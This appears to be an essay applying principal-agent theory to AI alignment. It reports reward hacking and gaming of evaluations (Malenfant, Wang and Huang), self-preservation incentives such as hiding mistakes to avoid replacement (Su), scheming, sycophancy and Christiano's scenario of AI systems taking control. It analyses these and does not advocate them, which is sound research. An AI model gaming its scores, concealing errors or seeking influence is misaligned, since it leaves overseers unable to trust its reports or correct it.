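Research is harder to check than code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Few clients could find judges who knew the question that well.

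Mathematics offers the best verification, but only for some results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

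The second premise is that the principal knows which actions the agent could take. Dane Malenfant's experiments in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* include a case where the outcome alone would have misled the principal. Two models each had to pick from a set of options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only a model's partner could find out which one, by paying a small cost, and then post a warning. An automated procedure rewrote the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the rate of paying for information fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The unsafe option had always had the highest listed value, and the new instructions exploited this. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

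The third premise, that each party cares only about its own payoff, is the one that alignment training tries to make false.

The fourth premise is that the principal knows the agent's attitude to risk. She has to discover a human analyst's attitude, but a developer can partly choose a model's. Standard reinforcement learning trains a model to get the highest average score, so if she scores the square root of a shop's profits instead of the profits themselves, the model will learn to pick sites as a cautious analyst would. It may not be equally cautious about choices unlike those in training.

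The fifth premise is enforcement. During training, the developer needs no court to enforce her scoring rule, because the algorithm applies it to every answer. But nothing compels her to keep a promise to the model. Once the system is deployed, people also have to rely on the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that lawyers and computer scientists both have ways to handle incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with, both central to the law of agency. For example, a shopping assistant that quietly prefers certain sellers raises a question of loyalty.

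The sixth premise, that the agent can refuse, fits an AI system least well. A model can decline a request, but it has no other employer to go to, and its developer can retrain it. So no participation constraint limits what the developer can impose, even if the system has interests of its own.

### Do smarter agents cost the principal more?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways delegating to AI could go wrong. First, he argued that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure. It is easier, for example, to measure whether a campaign persuaded Bob to vote for Alice than whether it helped him decide wisely. Companies and governments might therefore pursue profits or low complaint figures while losing sight of what those figures were meant to track. Second, he feared that training could produce systems that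 seek influence, behave as intended while that serves their goals, and eventually take control.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he accepted that hidden actions and noisy outcomes cause losses, but thought it plausible that the losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Losses in economists' models are usually modest, even though the models typically assume perfectly rational agents. He imagined a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

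Christiano answered that the same models make the principal perfectly rational too. A principal who can't follow her agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks his information. Hanson said that models with limited principals existed and didn't show huge extra rents. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed the dispute in 2020, searching for such models and asking several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, so there is little evidence either way.

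Stuart Armstrong challenged the example of the king. Edward V of England's protector deposed him, and the ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. But adult monarchs were overthrown too, so these cases don't show that a child is worse off with clever advisers. A fair test would compare how often child and adult monarchs were overthrown. Armstrong's better point is that economists mostly study places where courts and police stop an agent from taking over.

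#### How large would the rents be?

The two sides also disagreed about what Christiano had predicted. He said he expected ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, to accumulate until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. A king whose neighbour acquires cleverer advisers has to defer more to his own, even if they all serve him well. Hanson thought the manipulation described in the essay involved agency failures and not just a shift in relative wealth.

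Hidden effort doesn't by itself produce a rent. The risk-averse analyst on fees of 169 and 64 earned no rent, but the risk-neutral analyst with no money and no other job earned one. An AI system also starts without money, but it can accumulate rents only if it receives something it can keep. Carlier and Davidson suggest spare computing power that the system could use for its own purposes. They add that a system switched off after each task would have trouble saving anything.

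They list five difficulties in applying the theory, from most to least serious.

1. Economists rarely model an agent who is more capable than the principal.
2. Results depend heavily on exact assumptions, so a finding about one relationship may not hold for another.
3. Rents measure only part of the harm. If an agent spends his wages on a gun and shoots the principal, her loss isn't a rent.
4. Most models assume that someone can enforce the contract.
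5. Most models assume that the agent works for pay.

They thought the fourth assumption was reasonable as long as AI systems were about as capable as people, and they expected people to stop using systems they couldn't hold to a contract. But people might find out too late that they can't hold a system to a contract, or keep using it because their rivals do.

#### An action the principal never thought of

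The worked example shows why the second premise matters so much here. Suppose the analyst, on fees of 169 and 64, discovers that he can make any shop look successful for a year by borrowing in the client's name. The trick takes him no effort and raises his utility from 10 to 13, but the debt will cost the client 500. She expected to gain 92 on average and instead loses 549. If she had thought of the trick, she could have paid a flat 100 and gained 20. A cleverer analyst is more likely to discover such a trick.

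Carlier and Davidson doubt that we can learn much from models of this kind, because the disaster follows directly from the assumption that the client overlooked an action. Hanson replied that the model of supply and demand is also simple and still useful. The main uncertainty is still how often a principal will overlook something disastrous, which can't be determined from a model that lists every action in advance. The literature therefore gives Christiano little support for a claim that intelligence alone raises rents, but Hanson also has little reason to be reassured by it about systems that find actions their principals haven't considered.

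### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A contract is *incomplete* if it doesn't say what should happen in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that reward functions, the rules that assign scores to behaviour, are incomplete for similar reasons. People can't think of everything, and covering rare cases may take too much work. A court may be unable to verify a condition, and developers may not know how to teach it to an AI system. Contract writers and developers may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to fill them once they know more.

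Planning to revise the reward later can also cause problems, because the original reward affects which changes the agent will accept. When the parties to a human contract renegotiate, they bargain from the old contract, so the principal may have to pay the agent to accept a change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful, strategic AI system may likewise need to be "bought out" of its original reward. Buying out the system is difficult if training formed its preferences. A system that cares only about footfall will judge a new profit-based rule by its effect on footfall, so a high score under that rule won't compensate it.

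They also draw on Spence's work on signalling, in which education can distinguish able workers because it costs them less. If a badly aligned system loses more from human correction than a well-aligned one does, willingness to ask for help could be a sign of alignment. Another result works against oversight, since an agent may put more effort into gathering information when the principal knows too little to overrule him. Designers may therefore have to give up some performance to know enough to intervene.

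Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is to build AI systems that can fill gaps in a contract from law and custom. Suppose the client asks for the cheapest suitable lease, and the system finds one in a building that is due for demolition. She never excluded such buildings, but a human analyst would know that she didn't want one, and a judge would probably read the condition into the contract. The ability to infer such terms would help with honest misunderstandings. It wouldn't be enough for a system with a reason to ignore the implied term, since the mechanic who fits an unnecessary gearbox also knows what his customer would have wanted.

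### Alignment as an attempt to create an altruist

If training made a system care about its principal, the developer would need no proof of the outcome, just as goodwill meant that the client with the flat fee needed none. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a system that only partly cares about its principal. They treat reward hacking, the machine-learning counterpart of padding a report to raise its score, as a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem with several tasks.

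Let w be the weight that the principal puts on some quality of the work, and r the weight it has in the score. The system behaves as if it gave that quality a weight of

λr + (1 − λ)w if the score covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

The number λ measures how much the score, rather than the principal's aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing how a system behaves when it is being evaluated and when it is not. They claim only that the system's behaviour fits the formula, not that the system literally maximises anything.

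Suppose the principal values two qualities equally, and each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that the score covers only one of them and gives it the right weight. The system then divides its effort between the two qualities in proportion to the squares of their weights.

| λ | Effort on the scored quality | Effort on the other | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
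| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 71% |

In this example, the last column is the cosine of the angle between the principal's weights and the system's. The same angle measured distortion in the analyst's bonus.

Wang and Huang prove that some distortion is inevitable whenever λ is above zero and the score leaves something out. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the purpose of alignment training is to make λ small, and a distortion that causes a 5 per cent loss is very different from one that causes a 29 per cent loss. They also claim, wrongly, that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever the score underweights it. In the example, a scored quality whose weight is reduced to 0.9 still gets 78 per cent of the effort, because the unscored quality loses so much.

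Wang and Huang's argument about systems that use tools such as browsers and databases is more persuasive. Each tool can go wrong on its own, and so can each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools produce at least 19 things to check and 100 tools produce at least 1,090. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 53 to 9 per cent. But a test of the final result can cover many interactions at once, so coverage needn't fall that fast. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system will stop gaming its evaluation and start damaging it, but they offer only a partial analysis.

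#### Does the comparison with altruism hold?

An altruistic analyst cares about how the client does, but training can only reward an AI system for what someone believes is good for the client. If the people who score answers prefer agreeable ones, a model may learn to please them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. It may also be unclear whom the system should care about. S. Phelps and R. Ranson pointed out in 2023 that the company that trains a model and the person who uses it are usually different principals with different aims.

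Malenfant ran a more direct test with the game about unsafe options. He fixed the partner's behaviour, so that paying for the hidden information always made the team succeed. Helping cost a model 0.35 in lost reward plus a fee k. Success was worth 1 to the team, of which the model received a share α. A selfish model should therefore help only if

α > 0.35 + k.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly this way. It never helped when helping would have left it 0.05 worse off, and always helped when helping would have left it 0.05 better off. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. If k is 0.10 and a model's share is a quarter, helping lowers its reward by 0.20 and raises its partner's by 0.75, so an altruistic model would help if it valued its partner's reward at least about 27 per cent as much as its own.

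No fixed degree of altruism explains all the results, though. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent of the decisions where it stood to lose, but in only 14.8 per cent of those where it would lose just 0.05. An altruist should help more readily when it has less to lose. Fable's generosity also disappeared in the full game, where its partner was another model that might waste the information. There it acquired information 56 per cent of the time when this was free and 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15.

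The selfish pattern is equally hard to interpret. Sol may have followed the payoffs because the instructions presented them as its objective, which would be obedience rather than self-interest. In their written explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes mentioned protecting the partner from an unsafe choice. This could reflect concern for the partner or a trained habit of avoiding danger, and the game can't distinguish the two because helping was always consistent with both.

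### Agents that hire agents

In many current systems, one model divides a job among several others and combines their answers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervising model is then a principal in the economic sense. It can't see everything the other models have read or interpret their internal states, and it may never see their reasoning. The other models may also decide how much computation to use and which further models to call. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds this combination of choices to the theory of provider contracts.

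Rauba and colleagues are particularly concerned with *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues aims of its own. This may be hidden action, which calls for monitoring. But if the system had those aims before it was deployed, the problem is closer to adverse selection, which the standard model leaves out, and the remedy is to screen candidates. Screening should be easier than with people, since a developer can run the same model through thousands of trials, but it is less reliable if the model can recognise a trial. They also take from economics the remedy of changing the agent's payoffs, which works only if the principal can offer something that affects the agent's choices.

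A system may also serve its principal badly because it misunderstands its surroundings. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, study a principal who knows how the world works and an agent whose understanding is partly wrong. In simulations of a small problem, the principal promised this agent more than she would have promised a well-informed one, but ended up paying less and doing better.

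This can happen because the principal can offer the agent a payment that he overestimates his chance of receiving. Suppose a risk-neutral analyst has to do fieldwork, at a cost to him of 44, to choose a shop carefully. He believes that a carefully chosen shop has a 50% chance of winning a local award, but the real chance is 10%, and a carelessly chosen shop never wins. A bonus of 88 if the shop wins is then just enough to make him do the fieldwork. The bonus costs the client 8.8 on average, and the analyst loses about 35 on average by taking the job. Yılmaz and colleagues assume that the principal has the more accurate view and knows what each action costs the agent. Neither assumption is safe if her reason for delegating to an AI system is that it knows more than she does.

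### Paying an AI system

If a reward forms preferences during training, a principal might still want to motivate the finished system. Carlier and Davidson thought that replacing wages with some other resource would change agency models very little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes such a scheme for personal assistants that keep a memory and work for the same person over months. The assistant would earn computing time, memory, access to tools and continued operation by producing verified results. Su does not claim that the assistant has feelings or needs.

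The scheme sets three conditions for a genuine incentive. First, the principal must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it. Second, it must depend on verified outcomes, not on the agent's own reports. Third, it must change what the agent can do or gain, so a budget the agent can't spend doesn't count.

Su tested part of this in 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks. Mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computation on the hardest group of tasks raised success from 60 to 100 per cent, but at 4.8 times the cost, so each success cost almost three times as much. The extra computation would have lowered the cost per success only if the models had originally succeeded less than 21 per cent of the time.

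The second result doesn't show that computing time works as an incentive. Lending the analyst a car would let him visit more sites, but that wouldn't show that he would work harder to earn one. To test this, Su would have to promise computation for later tasks and see whether the model did better on the current one. In a simulation, the full scheme more than doubled the return on resources and cut gaming from 33 to 12 per cent, but the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives.

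A difference in tasks explains why Su's first result seems to conflict with Malenfant's, though both offered payoffs only in words. Malenfant's models, which responded precisely to the payoffs, had to choose between two actions whose payoffs defined the game, so working out the payoffs was the task. Su's models had to succeed at something difficult, and a promise couldn't make them more able. Neither experiment shows that a model wants what it is offered.

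Rewarding an AI system with continued operation gives it a reason to avoid replacement, including by hiding its mistakes. Su acknowledges that such a scheme has to limit incentives for self-preservation.

### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned system

People hire financial advisers whose fees they dislike because the advice is worth more than what they lose through the conflict of interest. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when the same reasoning applies to AI. It compares a system's alignment with its *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are) and its *reach* (the options and problems it can get to).

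They prove that a person willing to hand the system any decision, whatever it is about, needs near-perfect alignment with it. If she learned exactly what the system believed and valued, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two options. Handing over only a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment.

Suppose the client must choose between a site worth 300 and a worthless one, and can't tell which is which. If she chooses herself, she gets 150 on average. In four cases out of five, an AI system tries to pick the better site and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In the fifth, it favours a certain landlord regardless of quality, so it is right half the time. Overall it is right 82 per cent of the time, which gives her 246 on average. She therefore gains 96 by delegating, despite the bias.

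Now suppose she also lets the system sign leases. Once in fifty jobs, its favourite landlord offers a contract that costs her 6,000. The average loss is 120 per job, more than she gains from better sites. The system is no less aligned than before, but its bias is far more expensive when it signs leases.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, and the client has to estimate the rare losses as well as the common gains. The losses are much harder to estimate from experience, because a system could choose good sites for years before a ruinous contract appeared. The client can avoid relying on that estimate by letting the system recommend a site and having someone else read the lease before she signs it.
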